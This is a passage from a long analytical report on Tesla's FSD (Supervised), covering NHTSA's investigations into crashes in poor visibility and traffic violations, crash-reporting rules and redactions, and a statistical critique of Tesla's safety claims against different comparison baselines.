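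A low count also does not prove that the driving was safe. If the car cuts in and the driver behind has to brake, the owner may not notice or may not count it. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recommends recording near misses, harsh braking and late manoeuvres that force other people to react, alongside interventions and collisions. It also recommends evaluating the car and its supervisor together.

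Owners' reports are still useful for finding what goes wrong. If many people describe the same misread sign, Tesla or a regulator can test it. The reports are much less useful for comparing versions, and they can't confirm that version 15 is 25 times better.

### What one flawless drive proves

Many people form their opinion of FSD from a single ride. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that the software needs a critical intervention every 200 miles or every 2,000, and then rides 30 miles without one. A ride that long would go without a critical intervention 86% of the time with the worse software and 98.5% of the time with the better software. The ride therefore raises the probability that the software is the better one only from 50% to 53%.

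A much longer drive is stronger evidence, but weaker than it appears. If critical interventions occur at random every 2,000 miles on average, a 3,000-mile trip across the United States has a 22% chance of needing none. If ten owners attempt the trip, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. Owners who succeed are also the most likely to post a video.

To be 95% confident that the software averages more than 2,000 miles between critical interventions, a driver would have to cover about 6,000 miles without one. The same confidence in an average above 50,000 miles would require about 150,000 miles without one. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and Tesla would have replaced the software many times by then.

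Crashes are rarer still. Tesla's figures for the Netherlands, reported by Tesla North (2026), show 33 collisions in 158.7 million km of manual highway driving, or one every 4.8 million km, and one every 1.4 million km on other roads. At that second rate, a person who drives 20,000 km a year would have a collision about once in 70 years. Nearly every trip ends without a crash whoever is driving, so a safe trip is almost no evidence of whether FSD is safer than a person.

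These calculations assume that mistakes occur at random, but many depend on location. Anyone whose route crosses the small bridge in Zheng's neighbourhood would encounter the fault on the first day. A neighbour who takes a different road could drive for months before encountering it, possibly in more dangerous conditions, such as in the rain with a cyclist alongside.

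## 2024 to 2026: US investigations of poor visibility and traffic violations

NHTSA opened a defect investigation into FSD (Supervised) in October 2024 over crashes in glare, fog and dust, and another in October 2025 over traffic violations such as running red lights. NHTSA is also auditing whether Tesla reports crashes on time, which affects both investigations because much of their evidence comes from Tesla's reports.

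### From first questions to a recall

An investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA collects complaints and crash reports and sends the manufacturer written questions. The agency then either closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical study. It needs this step before it can seek a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). A manufacturer can recall its cars earlier, as Tesla did with the beta in 2023.

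Opening or upgrading an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. Each investigation covers millions of cars because it includes every car with the system, including those that have had no problems.

### Four crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the visibility investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after receiving reports of four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The fatal crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, according to The Verge (2024). The pedestrian was Johna Story, and Tesla later settled a lawsuit brought by her daughter.

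NHTSA first asked broadly whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026, the agency was concentrating on degradation detection, the function that should identify when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. This warning matters because a Level 2 system doesn't have to handle all poor visibility, but the driver needs to know when it can't.

### How the warning should work

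Tesla introduced degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began to rely on cameras alone, and sent it to existing cars as a software update. The company has not published a full description, but NHTSA's questions outline the main steps. The software has to detect from the images that something is impairing them, then determine whether FSD can continue. If it can't, the car has to alert the driver and hand over control, perhaps while slowing down.

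Each step takes time, and so does the driver's response. At 70 mph, a driver who starts braking 1.5 seconds after an alert and slows at 7 metres per second squared needs about 117 metres to stop. The alert therefore has to come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. That rises to 6.7 seconds for a driver who takes 4.5 seconds to respond, as the typical participant did in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator. If the alert comes only one second before, the car is 31 metres from the obstacle and hits it before either driver starts braking.

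Warning earlier will raise more false alarms, because the software has to act on weaker signs. For example, if something dangerously impaired the cameras on 100 of 10,000 trips, a sensitive setting might catch 90 of these cases but raise 500 false alarms. Only about 15% of the alerts would then be genuine, and drivers might learn to ignore them. A less sensitive setting might raise only 50 false alarms but catch only 60 of the cases.

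Drivers can't see what the cameras record, so they may need an alert even when they can see fog or a low sun themselves. A sun visor or sunglasses may give the driver a clear view while glare is blinding a camera, and the car may have driven well through similar conditions the day before. NHTSA suspects that some drivers in the crashes did not realise that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

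### What NHTSA found in nine crashes

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. The evaluation's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

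Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and it did not warn the driver in time that the car's cameras were impaired.

NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from the crash reports that manufacturers must file, and of the other two from other information supplied by Tesla. None came from an owner's complaint. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so nine is probably a minimum.

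Tesla has changed the system since the fatal crash on 28 November 2023. It reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* says the update might have prevented them, which is a stronger claim than the one in NHTSA's summary, because an earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it.

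In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had distributed the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns cover both the original and the updated versions. It extended the investigation to an estimated 3,203,754 cars, including those from the 2025 and 2026 model years, and began examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

#### Counting photons

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had made a breakthrough, which it calls direct photon counting, that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The idea is to give the neural network the sensor's raw light measurements before a processor turns them into an ordinary picture.

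Raw sensor data can help because an ordinary picture contains less information. A sensor might distinguish 4,096 levels of brightness where the picture has 256, so 16 levels in the raw data become one. If a grey car is only ten levels darker than the bright haze around it, the difference may disappear from the picture although the sensor recorded it. But raw data can't help if direct sun has pushed part of the sensor to its maximum, or if dust has blocked light from reaching the camera. The method could plausibly reduce problems with glare, but Tesla would need test results to support the much stronger word "eliminates".

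### Twenty-four questions for Tesla

NHTSA asked Tesla for those results on 2 July 2026. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 numbered requests, many with several parts. The agency asks which cars and software versions use photon counting, and how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also asks how long each step takes between an obstruction coming into view and the system disengaging.

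Several of NHTSA's questions concern how Tesla balances missed hazards against false alarms. The agency asks for counts of correct alerts, false alerts and missed cases, and for the side effects of any changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow message is less annoying when the alarm is false, but a driver watching the road, as Tesla requires, is more likely to miss it. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers.

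The agency also asks about "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The contents are not public, so it is unclear what the title refers to. The alleged defect is the failure to detect impaired cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA has not found that leaving out radar is a defect.

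In another request, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and descriptions, most of them posts by Tesla or Musk, and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the car has. Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A video that Musk shared shows a driver making an espresso, leaning back out of reach of the steering wheel and talking about taking a nap. These questions are relevant to a visibility investigation because drivers who believe that FSD works in all conditions have less reason to take over in fog.

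NHTSA also asked whether Tesla intends to file a recall over its changes to the system and, if not, what its technical or legal grounds are. Tesla had to respond by 12 August 2026, but it is unclear whether it met the deadline. A company that fails to answer fully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. As of 6 December, Tesla does not appear to have filed a recall, and the case appears to be open.

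If NHTSA seeks a recall, the remedy could again be a software update, such as one that warns drivers earlier or slows the car in glare. An update would be enough only if the cameras allow the software to detect the problem early enough, which is one reason the agency wants the detection distances.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA opened the traffic-law case, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and began with 58 reports, which described 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The table shows the main allegations in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Some reports describe more than one violation, so the same report can count in more than one row.

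| Alleged behaviour | Manufacturer's crash reports | Owners' complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, or failing to stop fully or detect the signal correctly | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, crossing a double yellow line or turning into a road the wrong way | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane that only goes straight | 4 | 6 | 1 |

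The six crash reports in the first row are the most serious evidence about red lights. In each case, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes injured people. In at least some of the crashes, the car appears to have stopped and then driven on while the light was still red. The owners' complaints are weaker evidence because NHTSA had not confirmed them, but some describe the same behaviour.

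Several incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state's transport authority and police, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since taken action at this junction, but that doesn't show whether FSD would correctly handle other junctions with a similar layout.

The problem in the third row resembles one in the February 2023 recall. The cause may be different now that a neural network does most of the driving, but such reports continued after the recall remedy.

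Carrier Management reported that Tesla did not immediately comment when the investigation opened but released an FSD update the same week. NHTSA's opening document does not establish whether that update addressed the violations.

### Could an attentive driver have intervened?

NHTSA accepts that the driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic law, so it is examining whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver can't supervise it. Such a driver can probably supervise FSD in some manoeuvres but not others.

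A car that sets off from a standstill at a red light is the easiest to stop. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the driver brakes hard after 1.5 seconds, it travels about 3 metres, which usually keeps it out of the crossing traffic.

A car that approaches a red light without slowing is harder to correct, because the driver first has to decide that it isn't going to stop. At 45 mph (20 metres per second), normal braking might begin 80 metres before the line. A driver who waits one second to see whether the car will brake, then takes 1.5 seconds to react, has 30 metres left and needs 29 to stop, even when braking hard. If the driver waits another half second, the car stops almost 9 metres past the line.

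A sudden move into an opposing lane can leave even less time. If an oncoming car is 60 metres away and both vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), they meet in two seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has half a second left to steer back. In some of the incidents NHTSA identified, the driver appears to have had little notice or opportunity to intervene.

These examples also show why NHTSA is interested in what the car displays. A driver could recognise the car's mistake before it reached the junction if the screen showed a green light when the signal was red, but would have good reason to expect the car to stop if the screen showed the red light correctly.

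Even where an attentive driver could have prevented a crash, NHTSA can still object to the design, as it did in the Autopilot investigation.

### Railway crossings

In September 2025, NHTSA told NBC News that it had contacted Tesla about FSD's failures at railway crossings. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that six drivers, four of whom had videos, had described problems to NBC, and that NBC found seven more videos online. Like other owners' videos, these show that the failures happen but not how often.

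In a complaint to NHTSA (2025), the owner of a 2026 Model Y described one such failure from September 2025. A flashing sign prohibited right turns because a train was coming, but the car turned right toward the tracks, and the owner had to brake hard. The owner reported having a video of the incident. Like the part-time school zones in Queensland, the turn restriction applied only some of the time.

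In a 2025 letter published by the Office of Senator Markey, senators urged NHTSA to open a formal investigation of FSD at railway crossings and to restrict FSD to the roads and weather it was designed for. When NHTSA opened the traffic-law case in October, it mentioned crossings as something it might examine. By December, it had explicitly included violations at railway crossings in the alleged defect. It has not published a finding on how often these violations happen or why.

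### A slow search through Tesla's records

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions about the traffic violations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) refers to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. Complaints had risen from 44 about eight weeks earlier, but this doesn't show that violations became more common, because publicity about the investigation may have encouraged more owners to complain.

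For each crash, NHTSA asks Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It should show what the system detected, displayed and planned to do, and when the driver steered or braked. NHTSA also asks Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and to explain how FSD resolves conflicts between its map data and its cameras, which might explain repeated mistakes at the same place.

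Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer NHTSA's 11 questions but asked for five more weeks on all but the first. It called the workload "unduly burdensome" because it had to answer two other large requests at about the same time. It also said that a search for words that might describe traffic violations had returned many irrelevant records, and that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) granted the extension to 23 February.

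Tesla also expected to process only ten relevant incidents a week, so 80 would take eight weeks and 400 would take 40. It planned to request a second extension. The software in customers' cars can change several times before the agency has the data on an older version, though the slow progress doesn't show that Tesla is hiding anything. As of 6 December 2026, the case appears to remain a preliminary evaluation, with no upgrade, closure or recall.

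### What Tesla has to report

Both investigations rely on the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, for Level 2 systems, manufacturers have to report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing.

The 30-second window prevents a manufacturer from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before impact. It also includes crashes in which the driver had been in control for up to 30 seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel more than 900 metres. A report that the system was engaged therefore does not establish that the system caused the crash.

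Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total. Electrek acknowledges that Teslas have probably also driven the most miles with assistance, so the company's large share is not evidence that its systems are more dangerous.

Tesla blacks out the description of the crash and the software version in almost all the public reports. It also withholds whether the car was on a road where Tesla intended the system to work. The company classifies all this as confidential business information and argues that publishing it would cause financial harm. Electrek found that General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their descriptions, although competitors could conceivably learn something from such details. Tesla's redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether a particular version has a recurring fault.

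NHTSA's separate audit covers crash reports that Tesla filed late or not at all. In August 2025, the agency listed more than 120 reports in *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Tesla had filed many such reports several months or more after the crash, although most had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of it. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. One of the late reports is about a crash in the visibility investigation.

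In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla when it had first learned of each crash, which the agency needs to know to determine whether Tesla missed the reporting deadline. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency also asked whether faulty communication equipment in the cars had delayed the data, and whether Tesla had finished checking its older records. It asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company blamed on a drunk driver. The driver's drunkenness alone would not exempt Tesla from reporting the crash if an assistance system had been on. NHTSA has not announced whether Tesla broke the reporting rules.

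### Fatal crashes with an unnamed system

Because of the redactions, the public often can't tell whether FSD or Autopilot was on in a fatal crash. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* notes that the two are indistinguishable in these filings. Electrek tries to identify the crashes by comparing the place, time, vehicle and outcome in Tesla's reports with police statements and local news. By 15 October 2026, it had matched nine.

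| Place | What happened | Speed in Tesla's report | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clute, Texas | The car left the road, killing the driver | 104 mph | Unknown |
| Lake Mary, Florida | A lorry hit the Tesla, which had stopped on a highway, killing a man in the car | 0 mph | Unknown |
| Mesa, Arizona | A pickup hit the Tesla, which had stopped on a highway, killing the driver | 0 mph | Unknown |
| Batavia, Illinois | The car hit a pickup while turning left, killing a passenger | Not given by Electrek | Probably FSD |
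| Moraine, Ohio | The car hit and killed a motorcyclist at a junction | Not given by Electrek | Unknown |
| Buena Vista Township, New Jersey | The car ran a stop sign, killing another driver | 4 mph | Possibly FSD |
| Vinemont, Alabama | The car left the road and hit two trees, killing a woman | 55 mph | Unknown |
| Pattonsburg, Missouri | The car left a highway and hit a guardrail, killing the driver | 73 mph | Unknown |
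| Vineland, New Jersey | The car crossed into oncoming traffic, killing a man in an SUV | Not given by Electrek | Unknown |

The left turn in Batavia is fairly good evidence that FSD was on, because Autopilot's lane-keeping does not turn at junctions. The stop sign in Buena Vista Township is weaker evidence, because Tesla has also offered a separate function for traffic lights and stop signs. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla's data confirm an assistance system was on, but it may not have been FSD.

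The reports don't establish the causes either. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* notes that neither police statements nor news reports had mentioned driver assistance in the Clute crash. Drivers can't start FSD above 85 mph, so the driver may have been pressing the accelerator at 104 mph. Police also considered a medical emergency possible. In Lake Mary and Mesa, the cars might have stopped because the drivers had not responded to warnings, or because of a fault. The blacked-out descriptions could help distinguish between these explanations.

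In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported another three deadly crashes from the federal filings. It is not known which of the two systems was on in each crash.

In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and a family is suing the company over the crash. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, which examines a single crash. The agency has opened nearly 50 of these involving Teslas and driver assistance since 2016, according to *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026). The driver had blamed Autopilot, but *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the NTSB confirmed in July that the driver had overridden FSD.

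The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), which suggests that the software did not cause the car to speed up. Without the pedal data, a report that FSD was on could have led readers to think it did.

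## What the crash numbers show

NHTSA's crash reports can't show whether FSD (Supervised) makes driving safer, because manufacturers don't have to report how far their cars have driven. Tesla has the mileage and uses it to claim that FSD is several times safer than the average US driver. Most of that advantage disappears when the comparison uses similar cars, the same kind of crash and the same roads. In Tesla's data, cars using FSD have about half as many serious collisions as Teslas driven manually. Part of that difference may come from when drivers choose to use the system.

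### From Autopilot to "seven times safer"

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for Autopilot in 2018. In the third quarter of that year, it reported 29.9 crashes per 100 million miles driven with Autopilot, and 52.1 for miles driven without it but with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking (Goodall, 2024, *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*). Drivers used Autopilot almost exclusively on freeways, where crashes are rarer, so the type of road may explain much of the difference.

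In January 2023, Tesla revised all its earlier reports. It removed crashes it had counted twice and combined manually driven cars with and without active safety features into one group. The combined group's crash rate was much higher than the rate Tesla had originally reported for most of those cars. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla had originally reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot, 48.8 without Autopilot but with active safety features, and 102.2 with neither. After the revision, it reported 21.6 with Autopilot and 101.6 without. Autopilot, which had appeared 2.0 times safer than manual driving with active safety features, now appeared 4.7 times safer than manual driving in general.

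A weighted average of 48.8 and 102.2 is 101.6 only if about 99% of the manual miles were driven without active safety features. But Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive. Goodall could not establish the reason for the discrepancy. Tesla's revised figures may leave out some of the data from cars with active safety features.

Tesla later published figures for FSD itself. In 2023, it claimed one airbag crash every 3.2 million miles with FSD Beta, against a US average of one every 600,000 miles, according to InsideEVs' *Check Out Tesla's FSD Beta Crash Stats*. In July 2025, its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car on FSD was ten times safer, but the data also included Autopilot. Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation that November. The new figures were 5.1 million miles between major collisions with FSD and 699,000 for the US average, a ratio of 7.3,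 according to EV Insider (2025). Musk's chart of "85% less crashes" shows roughly the same ratio as a percentage.

Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* instead gives 2.9 million and 505,000 miles. These figures are probably for non-highway roads, since Tesla's European submission also works out to 2.9 million miles for those roads. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, reports that Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions by November 2026.

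### What Tesla counts

The two figures in the ratio measure different things. The table combines the definitions from Tesla's European submission with the explanation of the US average on Tesla's website.

| | With FSD | US average |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | An airbag or another single-use restraint deploys in the Tesla | Police report the crash, and at least one passenger vehicle needs towing |
| Vehicles counted | The Tesla | Every vehicle in the crash |
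| Time window | FSD was on at some point in the last five seconds | None |
| Miles | Those driven with FSD | Those of all US vehicles, including trucks and motorcycles |

Suppose two cars collide, no airbags deploy and a tow truck removes one car. Both cars count toward the US average, but if one were a Tesla using FSD, Tesla would not count the crash as a major collision.

Tesla also counts minor collisions, in which no restraint deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A crash that kills a pedestrian could fall outside both categories, because a 2,000 kg car that hits a 75 kg person at 50 km/h loses only about 2 km/h from the impact.

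Tesla estimates some of the US averages using data from its own cars. The federal sources don't separate highways from other roads as Tesla does, so the company divides the national figure using the proportions in its manually driven fleet. It estimates the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, found it unclear how Tesla decides which roads are highways. He approved of counting crashes regardless of fault, which prevents the company from excluding collisions by blaming someone else.

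### Reuters' inquiry and Tesla's defence

In May 2026, Reuters published a review of Tesla's method by 11 traffic-safety researchers. Ten considered the statistics misleading marketing rather than a serious safety study. The article does not give the eleventh's view.

The most important published correction concerns the type of crash. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, counted only airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison, which the federal data allow. This reduced Tesla's advantage from tenfold to about threefold, and two other researchers checked the calculation. Benedetti did not conclude that FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws. He was correcting an older figure that included Autopilot. If the same factor applied to the newer ratio of 7.3, the result would be a little over 2.

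Vehicle age also favours Tesla. Its cars are 4.1 years old on average, while US vehicles overall average 12.8 years and often lack automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Koopman told Reuters.

Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions, but it defends its choice of baseline on its website. It considered three federal crash databases and chose the one for tow-away crashes because they were closest in severity to its own major collisions. The broadest database consists mostly of crashes with only property damage, and another covers only fatal crashes. Tesla also notes that many crashes are never reported to the police, including an estimated 32% of those with injuries. The missing reports make human drivers look safer than they are, which makes the comparison less favorable to Tesla. Tesla doesn't explain why it didn't use the airbag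 crashes within the database it chose.

Tesla makes a better argument when it treats the US average as secondary and compares Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with its own manually driven cars. It considers this comparison the "most direct and statistically valid" because the same equipment records the crashes in both groups.

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given its disputed statistics to regulators in the Netherlands and Sweden. Tesla sent the RDW a link to the statistics in a November 2024 letter, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, acknowledged that the figures were open to question but said they had "played no part" in the RDW's positive assessment (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026).

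NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and has taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

### The same cars on the same roads

Tesla's European submission allows a fairer comparison. It lists major collisions and miles driven, by road type, for Tesla's North American fleet from January to October 2025. Tesla says it spent several months checking the data with the RDW. The FSD figures cover only cars with HW4.

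Cars using FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, or one every 5.0 million miles. Older Teslas without active safety features had one every 850,000 miles, which makes FSD look 5.9 times safer. But manually driven Teslas with active safety features had one every 2.0 million miles, and compared with them FSD looks only 2.5 times safer. Better safety features probably account for much of the difference between the two comparison groups, although the owners of the older cars may also drive differently.

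The types of road matter too.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles with FSD | Same, driven manually with active safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 1.8 |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 3.2 |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 2.0 |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 1.7 |

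FSD drives a larger share of its miles on highways, where collisions are rarest, than people do. Because of this mix, a system only as safe as manual driving on every type of road would still appear 1.3 times safer overall. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as people did, it would appear 1.9 times safer, not 2.5.

| Comparison group | FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|
| US average, tow-away crashes | 7.3 times |
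| US average, airbag crashes (rough estimate using Benedetti's correction) | A little over 2 times |
| Older Teslas without active safety features | 5.9 times |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 2.5 times |
| The same Teslas on the same mix of roads | 1.9 times |

With this many collisions, chance would probably move the last figure only between about 1.7 and 2.2. The larger uncertainty is whether drivers use FSD in easier conditions. Reuters cites research showing that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. As an invented example, say cars have one collision per million miles in easy conditions and three in difficult ones, with or without FSD. If 90% of FSD miles but only 60% of manual miles are in easy conditions, the rate is 1.2 with FSD and 1.8 without it. FSD then appears 1.5 times safer even though it makes no difference. Tesla's fleet data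 don't control for such conditions, so the company describes its results as associations, not as proof that FSD caused the reduction.

The cars also still differ, because all the FSD cars have HW4 while the manual group includes older Teslas. Owners who pay for FSD may drive differently from those who don't, even when it is off.

Tesla's five-second window could also exclude some collisions. If, for illustration, a 30-second window like the one in NHTSA's reporting rule added 10% to FSD's count, the advantage would drop from 1.9 to about 1.8, though some of the added crashes would have nothing to do with FSD. Other crashes may be missing from Tesla's data altogether. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter pointing out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends Tesla its records. This would affect manually driven Teslas too, so it would distort the comparison with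 the US average more than the comparison with those cars.

Changes over time provide some evidence that the software itself helps. On urban collector roads, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manual driving hardly changed. On highways, FSD's rate showed no clear change.

The trend in 2026 is less clear. Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes with Tesla's assistance systems from January to September, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, and concludes that crashes rose faster than miles. The off-highway share of FSD miles also rose, from 36% to 42%, but at 2025 collision rates this would raise the overall rate by only about 7%. NHTSA's public filings don't separate FSD from Autopilot, so the crash counts can't establish that FSD became less safe.

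### Fewer collisions in Europe

Tesla has since published results for European customers. Between 10 April and 24 August 2026, Teslas using FSD had 12 collisions in 102 million km, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 627 in 1,296 million km. According to *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026), Tesla calculates that the manually driven cars had 4.1 times as many collisions per kilometre. In July, when FSD had covered 65 million km, the ratio was 5.2.

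European drivers also used FSD disproportionately on highways. After adjusting for the mix of roads, FSD's advantage is a factor of about 3.1. That estimate depends on only 12 collisions, so the true figure could be less than 2 or more than 5. The result is encouraging for Tesla, but it has the same problem that drivers chose when to use the system.

The human baseline also differs by continent. On highways, FSD in North America had almost exactly the same rate of major collisions as Europeans driving their Teslas manually. An advantage over American drivers therefore doesn't guarantee one over European drivers. This comparison doesn't show that FSD is useless in Europe, though, because the roads and drivers there are different.

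### Crash rates measure the car and the driver together

All these figures describe a car with a person supervising it. If FSD starts to run a red light and the driver brakes in time, the statistics include no collision. Ten of the researchers Reuters consulted objected that Tesla presents the figures as a comparison between its technology and human drivers, when both groups of cars have human drivers.

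In its European submission, Tesla argues that the driver's ability to take over is part of the system's safety. That is reasonable for deciding whether people should use FSD under supervision, but the same crash numbers can't show whether the car could drive alone.

Electrek assumed that versions before 15 needed a critical intervention every 2,000 miles. At that rate, drivers would intervene 2,500 times in the 5 million miles between major collisions. If just 1 in 100 of those situations would otherwise have ended in a major collision, the unsupervised car would have one about every 190,000 miles. That is ten times as often as a manually driven Tesla, even though the same car under supervision would have fewer major collisions than the manually driven one.

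Tesla has used its figures to claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year in the United States, about three-quarters of the country's road deaths. As Reuters reported, the estimate assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

### When nothing has happened yet

As with critical interventions, a record without crashes is stronger evidence of a low crash rate the more miles it covers. If crashes occur at random at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). This probability falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles without a crash, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n.

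Tesla's engineers and test drivers covered roughly a million miles with FSD in Europe, and the company reports no collisions due to the system's performance. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as one such collision every 330,000 miles. A fleet of manually driven European Teslas would have a 75% chance of covering a million miles without a major collision, so the result is weak evidence that FSD is safer.

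The Dutch record is longer. In June 2026, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reported about 24 million km driven "without any relevant incidents". If there were none, the upper limit on their rate would be one every 8 million km. But the RDW does not define "relevant", and Tesla North reported that Tesla's data list three collisions in the first 23.6 million km. The RDW's statement therefore can't mean that there were no collisions.

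The three collisions are more informative than the figure of zero, which is undefined. Manually driven Teslas in the Netherlands would be expected to have about 8.4 collisions over the same distances on highways and other roads. If FSD made no difference, the chance of three or fewer would be only about 3%. This is fairly good evidence that the collision rate was lower with FSD, but it doesn't show whether the software, the drivers or the conditions were responsible.

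The Dutch distance, 15 million miles, is far too short to establish a death rate. Even with no deaths, the upper limit is 20 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.34 in 2022. At that rate, 15 million miles would produce an average of 0.2 deaths, and there would be none 82% of the time. The Dutch record is therefore compatible with a death rate 15 times that of US traffic, or a much lower one.

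FSD would have to drive about 224 million miles (360 million km) without a death before the upper limit fell below the US rate. By September, European customers were driving about a million km a day with FSD, so they could cover that distance in about a year. But even a much safer system would probably have some deaths over that distance. If FSD halved the death rate, it would have to drive about 900 million miles, with six deaths on average, before we could be equally confident that it was safer than the US average.

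Tesla's customers have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD, which is enough to estimate a death rate. At the US rate, about 87 people would have died in crashes over that distance. But Tesla's collision statistics don't count deaths, and its redactions usually prevent outsiders from telling which fatal crashes involved FSD.

### Driverless taxis in Austin

Taxis without a supervisor provide more direct evidence of what the software can do alone. Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees in the front passenger seats and others watching remotely, all able to take control. By May 2026, it had about 50 taxis there, and only some still had an employee on board. The earlier miles were also supervised, so they show how the cars and humans perform together.

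Former employees told Reuters that Tesla filmed and annotated the Austin service area for months and trained the software on the streets there. Its data-labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a customer's car would drive unsupervised in a town Tesla had not prepared for.

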